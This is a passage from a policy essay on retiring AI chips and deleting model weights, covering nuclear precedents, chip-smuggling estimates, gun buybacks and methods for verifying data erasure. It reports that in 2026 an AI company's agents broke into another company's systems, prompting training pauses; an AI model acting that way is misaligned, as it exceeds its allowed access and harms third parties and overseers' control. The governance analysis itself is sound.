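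Russia kept thousands of other warheads, so it was selling a surplus and didn't have to trust the United States with its survival. USEC, the company that handled the American purchases and was later privatized, recovered the money by selling the fuel to electricity companies. USEC paid for each shipment after delivery, so neither side had much to lose if the other withdrew.

Both the United States and Russia nearly abandoned their uranium deal. The United States paid cash only for the enrichment work and gave Russia natural uranium in return for the uranium content, according to the EIA, the US energy statistics agency. Russia had trouble selling this natural uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* reports that in September 1998, President Yeltsin told President Clinton he was about to announce the end of the deal. Seven weeks later, a US law provided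 up to $325 million to buy the natural uranium left unsold from two years of deliveries, according to the US government's chronology *HEU Agreement*. In March 1999, Russia also signed a contract with a group of Western companies for later supplies of the uranium.

The next crisis came from the American side. The market price of enriched uranium dropped in the late 1990s while USEC was still paying a fixed price, according to Arms Control Association's *United States, Russia Approve New "HEU Deal" Contract*. USEC wanted a 15 per cent cut throughout 2001, and the Russian company refused. Bleek's *U.S., Russian Companies Tentatively Agree on 'HEU Deal'* reports that shipments stopped until the two companies reached terms in February 2002. Nuclear Engineering International put the reduction at about $20 from $90 per unit of enrichment work. The price followed the market from then on.

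The deal survived because both governments wanted it enough to change the terms, and the final shipment left St Petersburg in November 2013. They didn't extend it, although a 2008 US law had offered Russia better access to the American fuel market if it kept diluting weapons uranium after 2013 (Zarate, 2008, *How Much More Bomb Uranium Will Russia Blend Down?*).

A chip buyback would have the advantage of paying owners on delivery. Shredded chips have very little resale value, so a government would have to pay the whole sum from taxes.

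### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons partly in return for promises. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. In the Trilateral Statement of January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send them all to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would advance Russia $60 million for this from the weapons-uranium deal. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

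Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel worked, and the last warheads left in 1996. But the security assurances didn't protect Ukraine from Russia, which annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. By then Ukraine had no warheads to take back. The Budapest Memorandum obliged the other signatories to consult, and to go to the UN Security Council if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but it didn't oblige them to fight.

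It's far from clear that Ukraine could have kept a usable arsenal, or that refusing to give it up would have left the country safer. Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the weapons and pay for their upkeep while Russia and the United States both opposed it. But after Ukraine's experience, other governments would surely want more in return for a similar surrender. Ukraine itself now wants a firmer guarantee. In December 2024, its foreign ministry declared that it would accept no substitute for full NATO membership.

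An owner who destroys chips loses their full value on the first day, while a rival's promise not to race ahead has to hold for years. A sensible owner would have almost no reason to rely on that promise unless breaking it would hurt the rival. It is better for both to destroy their chips at the same time because less then depends on promises, though the rival could still buy new chips the next day.

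### The AI companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its one-sided pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is what the two-company example predicts, because the old pledge meant stopping alone, and a company that stops alone can expect to lose more as its rivals get closer.

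A conditional pledge, in the sense used here, would oblige Anthropic to stop as soon as enough rivals had signed the same contract. Nobody has offered Anthropic such a contract, so the new policy isn't a conditional pledge.

Companies have paused training for short periods when their own systems got out of control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training in August, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which resumed on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). So competition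 doesn't always prevent a company from stopping alone. But these pauses addressed dangers for which the companies themselves would have been held responsible, and a company that expects to resume in a few weeks gives up little.

None of these companies is known to have destroyed any chips as part of its pause. A pause leaves the hardware in place, and the company can use it to serve customers or run safety tests in the meantime. OpenAI could restart its largest run in August only because it still had the chips.

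The calls for a slower pace followed the same pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that step, according to the news agency ANI. A company can admit evaluators alone without falling far behind, but it could lose by slowing down alone, and neither company committed to doing that without the others.

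A pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI to retire compute wouldn't be enough on its own, because they rent almost all their chips. If either company gave up 100,000 H100s during a shortage, the cloud company would rent them to another customer, possibly a rival that had refused to sign. The cloud company would have to sign as well, and it would want to be paid for the chips.

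## Reaching chips that no register lists

The fourth premise is that a scheme reaches enough of the stock, including chips that aren't on any official list. No government is known to keep a complete register of AI chips. Researchers can estimate how many chips exist and who bought most of them, but some have changed owners since, and smugglers have moved others to countries that aren't supposed to have them. To collect those chips, a scheme has to attract people who would rather stay unnoticed.

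### Why reach needs a denominator

Officials can easily count the chips a scheme collects. The share of chips it reaches is harder to work out because it also depends on how many chips exist. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and owners surrender 90,000 of them. The scheme has reached 90 per cent of registered chips, but if the country has another 50,000 unregistered chips, it has reached only 60 per cent of the total, and 60,000 chips remain instead of 10,000.

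Smuggled AI chips in China could outnumber those imported legally or made there. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million. If owners surrendered all the legal and home-made chips but none of the smuggled ones, a scheme would reach 81 per cent of the total at the low end of that range and 43 per cent at the high end.

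Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. They concentrated on the sites countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which they often learn about from national intelligence agencies. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules.

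*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats hidden data centres and scattered chips as a separate problem from checking what happens at declared sites. Whistleblowers, spies and interviews with staff could all help, and governments could start using them fairly soon. How much they would reveal depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. But Baker and colleagues only consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a few hundred chips in an office building would be too small a target for their checks.

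### Ways to count missing chips

The most direct method is to subtract the chips an owner can show from the chips that sellers delivered. For example, according to news reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 weren't necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI says anywhere from zero to 50,000 could have reached China.

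Subtraction works less well for the whole world. Epoch AI's ownership figures put about 24 per cent of the world's compute, or 4.8 million H100-equivalents, outside the five biggest American owners and the Chinese companies. This share belongs to xAI, smaller cloud companies, universities and everyone else, and the figures can't show how much of it smugglers have since moved. A 5 per cent error in the world total would be a million H100-equivalents, probably more than smugglers have brought into China. Chipmakers' sales records would be much more precise, at least about each chip's first buyer.

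Customs records offer another check, because the exporting and importing countries both record each shipment. The importer's figure is normally a little higher, since it includes insurance and other shipping costs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, a persistent gap is direct evidence that one side is misreporting.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a finding of this kind from September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Shipping costs can't explain a sixfold difference. In the two largest alleged smuggling cases, an H100-equivalent was worth about $17,000. At that rate, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 190,000 of them. Some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, and the figure covers only one route.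 Adding it to estimates drawn from prosecutions and news reports could count some chips twice.

Researchers who look for individual cases find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought. It also identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The gap in the Malaysian records is more than 200 times that amount. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Estimating a total from known cases requires guessing what share of cases is discovered.

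### How many chips smugglers have brought into China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's compute at the time and a third of China's. It combines an estimate based on chips that went missing outside China with one based on chips that dealers were selling inside it.

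To estimate how many chips are missing, Epoch AI collected indictments and news reports that together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of these, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false reports and for chips that never arrived, then divided the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has become public.

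A rough version of this calculation starts with three-quarters of the chips in the largest case, half of those in the second largest and all of the rest, which gives about 190,000. Cutting a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves about 150,000. If these are a quarter of the true total, smugglers brought in about 600,000 chips. The total falls to about 190,000 if the share is 80 per cent and rises to 1.5 million if it is 10 per cent. Epoch AI's full model gives 530,000 for this side, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty seems to come from the guess about what share of smuggled chips the reported cases cover.

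Epoch AI based the guess of a quarter partly on tax evasion, where about 25 per cent comes to light, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33 per cent. It expects the authorities to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching one repeat offender exposes earlier deals. This is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. (The text gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent, and a footnote gives it as 10 to 60.)

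Epoch AI estimated the number of chips on sale in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. The model uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with each normally selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for chips that users obtained without a dealer. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

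Averaging the two sides gives the 660,000 figure and a narrower range than either side has alone. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the errors on the two sides were unrelated. Both sides depend heavily on what journalists happened to find, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

Earlier estimates are lower but broadly consistent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. CNAS also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although it called this data patchy and likely unreliable.

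*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between the three estimates is less reassuring because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model of the dealers. A single new case can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the largest case.

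None of the estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether smuggling will rise or fall, because the United States has loosened its export controls on paper and the authorities have disrupted several large operations.

Even the lowest estimate would be a serious problem for a strict agreement. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. By the arithmetic in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a buyer with 300 H100s could reach the treaty's training limit in about 39 days. Plan A allows for more hidden chips, but its planners still think they can find 98.5 per cent of the existing stock. If smuggled chips in China make up 3.3 per cent of that stock, the planners would have to find more than half of them to reach that figure, even if they found every other chip in the world.

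### What gun buybacks have reached

Gun buybacks are the best-measured attempts to collect things that the authorities can't fully list. The table shows how many guns several schemes collected and how many there were to collect.

| Scheme | Could owners refuse? | Guns | Estimated stock | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US local buybacks, 335 events, 1991–2015 | Yes | Usually 1,000 or fewer per event | 393 million nationwide | Below 0.1% for all events together, at 1,000 guns each |
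| Australia, 1996–97 | Not for banned types | Over 640,000 surrendered | About 3.2 million in private hands | 20% |
| New Zealand, 2019 | Not for banned types | About 56,000 surrendered | No reliable count | Unknown |
| Canada, individual owners, 2026 | They could refuse the money but not the ban | 68,793 declared | 166,555 of the banned types | 41% declared |
| New South Wales, November 2026 | Only for guns that new limits allow | 1,949 surrendered, 8,946 more offered | 1,158,654 | 0.2%, or 0.9% with those offered |

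The American schemes are the only purely voluntary ones in the table. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* reports that cities typically pay between $25 and $200 per gun. The first buyback, in Baltimore in 1974, was unusually successful and collected about 13,500 guns at $50 each. The Journalist's Resource, which describes the 335 events in the study's data, notes that buybacks don't usually recover a large share of a community's guns.

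Gun buybacks mostly attracted people the police weren't worried about. In Seattle in 1992, the participants' average age was 51, and 17 per cent of the guns they brought didn't work. Studies of other cities also found that participants mostly came from groups with a low risk of committing crimes, and that their guns were older than average. Some sellers in Baltimore were afraid that someone would steal their gun or use it in anger. A chip buyback with a modest price would probably attract similar sellers, such as a university that has stopped using its A100s, and would be much less likely to attract someone who had built a cluster in secret.

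Australia's scheme of 1996–97 collected 20 per cent of the country's 3.2 million private guns, a larger share than any other scheme, but it accompanied a ban on self-loading rifles and some shotguns. Many of the 3.2 million guns stayed legal, so 20 per cent is not the share of banned guns that people gave up.

The buyback didn't permanently reduce the number of guns in Australia. The Straits Times' *Australian government says firearms hit a record high in 2025* gives the total as 4.1 million. Australia has fewer guns per person than in 1996 because its population has grown by about half. If a fifth of the world's AI chips were retired, chipmakers would replace them in less than three months at the current rate of growth.

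New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings. Owners handed in about 56,000, but the country had no register of most guns, so nobody could say what share of the banned guns that was.

Canada had better estimates, but they could still be far off. Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock*, citing records presented to parliament, reports that individuals had declared 68,793 of an estimated 166,555 guns by 9 June 2026. Earlier official estimates ranged from 125,000 to 175,000, which would make the share declared 39 to 55 per cent. The same records give an estimate of about 180,000 guns held by individuals and businesses together, which leaves only about 13,000 for businesses. Yet businesses had claimed 74,073 by then. The estimate may have left out guns that businesses had already handed in, but otherwise it was badly wrong.

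*Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (Global News, 2026) reports that the budget was meant to cover 136,000 guns from individuals. Owners had declared more than 67,000 by the deadline, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why so many stayed away. The deadline mattered more. *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (Bronskill, 2026) puts the count at just over 51,000 with a week to go, which means almost a quarter of the declarations came in the last week. Some of the owners who didn't declare their guns may be waiting for the Supreme Court to rule on the ban.

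Canada's scheme had advantages that a scheme for smuggled chips would lack. The owners had licences and had bought their guns legally, officials wrote to them directly, and keeping the guns may eventually lead to criminal charges. Even so, by the government's estimate, well over half of the guns went undeclared.

New South Wales has only just started its gun buyback. The payments support a new limit of four guns for most owners, as Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* explains, so the scheme is partly compulsory. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reported that owners could return hundreds of thousands of guns, but Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) counts fewer than 11,000 surrendered or offered so far. It is too early to call this a failure, because only six police stations were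 due to accept guns at the start, and owners of expensive guns have good reason to wait until early 2027, when the maximum payment rises from A$1,000 to A$10,000.

Australia's national gun buyback also has limited coverage, which higher payments could not fix. Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined, and about 70 per cent of the country's guns are elsewhere. The other states and territories have either set up similar schemes or ruled out a buyback.

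### Fewer guns and less crime

A buyback can reduce the number of guns without reducing crime. The 2025 version of *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* rules out a fall in gun crime of more than 1.2 per cent in the year after an American buyback. An earlier version found a small rise in gun crime during the first two months. One would expect little effect on crime from schemes that collect few guns, mostly from people unlikely to commit crimes with them.

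The more hopeful results are hard to interpret. Boston bought 1,019 handguns in 2006, and shootings fell by 30 per cent over the next four years, but the buyback was part of a larger campaign against crime. One study linked Australia's buyback to far fewer gun suicides. Other researchers then used the same method and found a fall in deaths that didn't involve guns, so something other than the buyback may have been responsible.

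The American results are therefore a poor guide to the effects of retiring a large share of the world's chips. They are more useful as a warning about small schemes, since a government could destroy 10,000 chips from universities and small companies without affecting the projects it was worried about.

### Would an amnesty bring out smuggled chips?

No government seems to have tried an amnesty for smuggled chips. Simple arithmetic suggests that an amnesty without payment wouldn't attract many dealers.

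Suppose a dealer outside China has 100 smuggled H100s that would sell for $5 million. The authorities have a 25 per cent chance of catching him, in which case he loses the chips and pays a fine. Surrendering the chips under an amnesty earns him nothing. Selling them is better unless the fine exceeds $15 million, because a 75 per cent chance of gaining $5 million is worth as much as a 25 per cent chance of losing $15 million. If the chance of catching him is only 5 per cent, the fine has to exceed $95 million.

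The lower chance may be closer to the truth, since CNAS notes that smuggling American technology into China has rarely led to penalties. Prison is a stronger threat for some people, and a few frightened dealers would take the offer. But if governments were likely to repeat the amnesty, smuggling would become safer, because a dealer could carry on and surrender whatever chips he still had at the next one.

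Governments might do better to pay for information. CNAS recommends rewards for people who report export violations, modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. It thinks some known smuggling cases could each have led to penalties of over $200 million. An informant in such a case could earn $20 million or more and expose thousands of chips. Even if the chips were already out of reach, officials would know better how many were missing.

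CNAS also wants American officials to know whenever a restricted chip is exported or changes hands. It wants chip designers to add software that lets owners prove a chip isn't in China. These measures would mostly help with chips sold from now on.

### Paying more than the market price

If new chips were still on sale, David Krueger's mark-up for unaccounted-for chips would encourage people to buy chips for resale. American officials raised the same objection to gun buybacks in the 1970s, when they refused Baltimore's police commissioner federal money to continue the city's scheme.

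The problem is worse with smuggled chips because the same chip costs more in China than elsewhere. Three of the deals that Epoch AI lists covered about 2,000 chips for $103 million, about 2,400 for $120 million and about 4,800 for $230 million, or about $50,000 per chip including its server. Epoch AI notes that prices on this market can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges.

A Chinese company that still needed its compute would want enough money to replace the chips it gave up, so a scheme would have to offer at least the local price. Smugglers already make a profit at that price, or they wouldn't supply the chips, so any offer the company accepted would also pay for smuggled replacements. If a government bought 10,000 chips for $60,000 each, much of the $600 million could end up with smugglers.

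The number of chips worldwide would still fall while factories were sold out, but the number in China might hardly change. This would be a poor result for a government that wanted both to slow AI and to enforce its export controls.

A cut-off date would exclude newly made chips, but smugglers could still bring in older ones from abroad. To exclude those, officials would need to know where each chip was on the cut-off date, and if they knew that, the chips would already be on a register. The scheme could instead pay the same price everywhere, so that nobody gained by moving a chip to another country before selling it. But at $25,000, roughly the price of an H100 from an ordinary owner, few Chinese companies would sell.

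Broken chips may be an exception. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it isn't known how easily other engineers could repair them. Holders might sell faulty chips cheaply if they couldn't get them fixed, though buying these would remove little compute.

### Holders under another government

Most of the smuggled chips are presumably in China, where Epoch AI says selling them is legal. A Chinese company therefore doesn't need an amnesty from its own government. An American amnesty could protect it from sanctions, but the company would have to admit to buying restricted chips, and a later administration might use the admission against it. An American president would also find it very hard to justify paying companies that had got around American export controls.

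China's government could make the offer itself. It is probably better placed than anyone else to find the chips, because its customs service recorded the servers that seem to be missing from Malaysia's export figures. But it would have little reason to give up about a third of the country's compute unless the United States gave up something comparable. The owners would then be responding to a deal between two governments, and a Chinese company probably could not refuse its part.

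Chinese companies also rent a lot of compute abroad, which is generally legal under American rules. ChinaTalk puts it at about a million H100-equivalents, more than twice its estimate of smuggled chips, though the true figure could easily be 600,000 or 1.8 million. Much of the compute is in South-East Asia, and foreign cloud companies own some of the chips. Those companies could sell them to a scheme without asking Beijing, once their contracts with customers allowed it. A scheme that wanted to reduce the compute available to Chinese developers would probably find these chips easier to buy than smuggled ones.

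### Reach by class of holder

A scheme that bought every chip from the five largest American owners would have a reach of 71 per cent. To get above 95 per cent, it would also have to buy from nearly every other owner, including Chinese companies. Chips in large data centres are easier to find, even in China. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. But size doesn't make owners more willing to sell, and some of the least willing have chips that nobody has counted.

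The sizes in the table are for the end of 2025, when the total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. Some groups overlap, because AI developers rent chips from cloud companies and a smuggled chip may also be counted under its first buyer. The columns on visibility and willingness are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Holder | Size in H100-equivalents | Visibility (judgement) | Likely willingness (judgement) |
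|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest American owners | About 14 million | High | Would sell some chips at the full market price, older ones first |
| AI developers | OpenAI 1.7 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, nearly all rented; xAI roughly 660,000 | High | Low unless rivals give up chips too |
| Smaller cloud companies, small firms and universities | Up to about 4 million, with no good breakdown | High for large sites, low for a few dozen chips | Moderate; the most likely to accept an ordinary payment |
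| Chinese companies, legal and home-made chips | Just over 1 million | Moderate from abroad, high for their own government | Low without Beijing's approval |
| Holders of smuggled chips in China | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 | Low from abroad | Very low for a foreign offer, except for broken chips |
| State and military projects | Unknown | Large buildings are visible, but their purpose may not be | Close to zero without a deal between governments |
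| Owners of consumer graphics cards | Unknown; tens of millions of cards, most far weaker than an H100 | Very low | Would sell old or broken cards cheaply and keep the ones they use |

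## Deleting weights that a developer still controls

The fifth premise, which applies only to weights, is that no copies exist besides the ones owners give up. It is most likely to hold for a model that one company trained and never released, because nobody can have downloaded it and the company controls every file. Even then, the company has to find all its copies before it can erase them, and outsiders have few ways to check that it did.

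### Where the copies are

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A version compressed to half a byte per weight takes up 0.5 terabytes and may work nearly as well.

Training leaves many more files. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a snapshot from which they can restart the run if machines fail. A checkpoint usually also contains the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of removing training data from language models, points out that two models with identical weights but different optimizer states would develop differently if training continued. With its optimizer state, a checkpoint of the trillion-weight model might take up 14 terabytes. A developer who saved one every day for 90 days and kept them all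 would have 1,260 terabytes to erase. The last few checkpoints matter most, because someone who had one could finish the training cheaply.

| Copy | Where it usually is | What a complete deletion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The developer's main storage | Erase the file and any key that decrypts it |
| Training checkpoints | Storage attached to the training cluster | Erase at least the later ones, with their optimizer states |
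| Copies in use | Chip memory and local drives, often at several sites | Switch off the machines and erase their drives |
| Backups | A second site or an archive | Find and erase each one |
| Variants | Compressed or further-trained versions, and smaller models trained on the original's answers | Decide which ones count as the same model |
| Partners' copies | Cloud companies and outside testers | Ask each partner to erase its copy, and trust its answer |

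Even an unreleased model may be on another company's hardware, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European privacy rules, treats sharing weights with a known partner as a release that nobody can withdraw. That may be too pessimistic about a cloud company with a contract and a reputation to protect, but the developer still depends on the company's records to confirm that the weights were deleted.

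A log of large transfers would be a good place to start looking for copies. Baker and colleagues note that the weights are a cluster's main output at the end of training, so most copies have to leave the cluster at some point. They also warn that software can't assume that whatever leaves is the trained weights.

### Erasing a drive

Ordinary deletion often removes only a file's index entry, and the data stay on the drive until something else overwrites them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the standards agency NIST, sets out how American agencies should erase data more thoroughly. It treats data as gone once recovering them is infeasible for a given level of effort, so the right method depends on who might try to recover them.

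In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish between clearing, purging and destroying. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands and protects against simple recovery tools. Purging prevents even an advanced laboratory from recovering the data, but may leave the drive usable. Destroying also prevents laboratory recovery, and makes the drive unusable. Some organisations used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection.

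Overwriting is less reliable on flash drives, which have spare capacity that the user can't reach. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but offers only 900 to the user. The drive moves data around to spread the wear, so pieces of an old file can remain in the hidden part. Many drives have a built-in command that erases everything, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly. Shredding isn't always enough either, because small fragments hold more data as drives become denser. The draft recommends shredding only for the least sensitive data.

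Fragments left after deletion are probably less dangerous for model weights than for most secrets. A thief who recovers 5 per cent of a model's weights almost certainly can't run the model, while 5 per cent of a customer database would still reveal real customers' details.

The most practical method for a large developer is to destroy encryption keys. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them and later erases the key, which leaves only unreadable data. This usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the file. It may also be the only way to purge cloud storage, because the customer can't reach the physical drives. The method fails if the weights were on the drive before encryption began, or if a backup of the key survives. According to NIST's summary of the changes, its final guidance, published in September 2025, keeps key destruction and clarifies when an organisation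 may rely on keys managed outside the device. For most other techniques, the guidance refers readers to separate technical standards.

But a key is even easier to copy than a model, because it is typically 32 bytes long and an employee could write it on a piece of paper. The chips also normally need decrypted weights to run the model, so someone with enough access to those machines could have saved an unencrypted copy at any time.

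Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its sensitive data are, and warn that otherwise it will probably lose control of some. They are also writing for owners who want the data gone, whereas an owner paid to delete a model may secretly want to keep it.

### Proving that a device is empty

Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem in which the device may give false reports. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to clear malicious software from small devices, such as sensors, without taking them apart. The basic method has four steps.

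1. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory.
2. The device writes these data over everything it had stored.
3. The device sends the same data back.
4. The inspector checks that they match.

Random data can't be compressed, so if an inspector sends enough to fill a device's memory and the device returns all of it, the device has no room left for anything else. The proof doesn't depend on any calculation being hard, which is unusual in cryptography. To save time, the device can return a short checksum instead of the full data. The end of the inspector's message serves as the key for the checksum, so the device can't start calculating it until the whole message has arrived.

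The method works only if the device has exactly as much memory as the inspector thinks, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) says the proof is "trivially defeated" if the device can pass the data to another machine and let that machine answer. To prevent this, the paper proposes asking the device a series of quick questions about random parts of its memory and timing the answers.

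Timing is a good way to detect a distant helper. Light in a fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, a delay that is easy to notice. A helper in a rack 10 metres away adds only about 100 nanoseconds, so an inspector in a data centre would also have to disconnect the machines or test everything in the building at once.

Nobody seems to have tried these methods on anything like a data centre. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three small devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. Slow devices took several seconds. The amount of memory alone wouldn't rule out a larger test, since filling 1,260 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 28 hours.

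A bigger problem is that some methods cover only part of the memory. In one example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, a timed test of an 8-kilobyte memory guarantees that 90 per cent of it is full of new data, with at most a one in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. On a sensor, the remaining 10 per cent is too small to hide much. If the same share of a 1,260-terabyte store went unchecked, it could hold 63 copies of a 2-terabyte model. The guarantee might be better for a large store, but to rule out even one copy, the inspector would need to prove that well over 99 per cent was full.

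These tests also don't show that a laboratory couldn't recover the old data, because their inventors only wanted to stop malicious software from running. An inspector would still have to purge or destroy the drives afterwards.

Chip memory is a smaller worry, because a GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. For chips that have to stay on, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to judge from the speed of a calculation whether data are in the GPU's own memory or elsewhere. In principle, an inspector could use this to check that the memory is full of harmless data. But the paper presents the measurement as a rough indicator and doesn't claim that it would prevent all cheating.

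### Copies that nobody declares

A proof of erasure covers one particular device, so no number of such proofs can show that there isn't a copy of the weights on another. If a company declares 10,000 drives and proves that every one is empty, the inspector gets the same results whether or not an engineer has a copy on a portable drive at home.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list proving negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. They don't think governments could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but they expect that five years of serious effort would make it possible. A hidden copy of a model is harder to detect than a hidden training run, because it needs no data centre or electricity until someone uses it.

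Research on "unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, has the same gap. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues have the company prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure. Inspecting the new model isn't enough, because training with or without a given piece of data can lead to identical weights. But a company can run the procedure honestly and still keep the old model. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which develops a similar proof for models on users' own devices, explicitly leaves physical deletion of the earlier weights out of scope. *Unlearning at Scale* likewise doesn't claim to have erased data from backups, caches or checkpoints.

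Quantum encryption can make deletion provable, but not for model weights that already exist as an ordinary file. In a scheme that Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam published in 2020, a sender encrypts a message using quantum particles, and the recipient can later prove that they destroyed it without reading it. This works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, whereas anyone with access to an ordinary file can copy it perfectly.

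The remaining way to detect a hidden copy is through the people who handled the file. As with hidden chips, interviews and whistleblower programmes work better when more people know the secret. They could work quite well in a company where 50 people had access to the weights and any of them could earn a large reward for reporting a copy, but badly if one person had made the copy and told nobody.

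The seller also has little to lose by keeping a copy. Storing 2 terabytes with a commercial cloud company costs about $50 a month, which is negligible next to a payment of, say, $100 million for deleting the model. The buyer could pay in instalments over ten years and stop if a copy turned up. That would discourage the seller from selling the copy or using it openly, but not from storing it secretly.

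Controlling copies from the start would be easier than tracing them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests security strong enough to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of the site. For example, if the only link out of the building carried 10 megabits per second, sending out a 2-terabyte file would take more than 18 days. Deleting the model would then mean erasing the storage in one known building. But developers trained today's models without such limits, and nobody can now reconstruct every transfer.

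### Deletion by order

American regulators have already forced several companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The FTC had accused Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

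The FTC relied mainly on the company's own statements. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in writing, and the FTC could demand sworn reports, ask for records and interview staff. The order didn't require an inspector to search the company's servers. A false statement could have led to prosecution or heavy fines, but only if someone discovered it.

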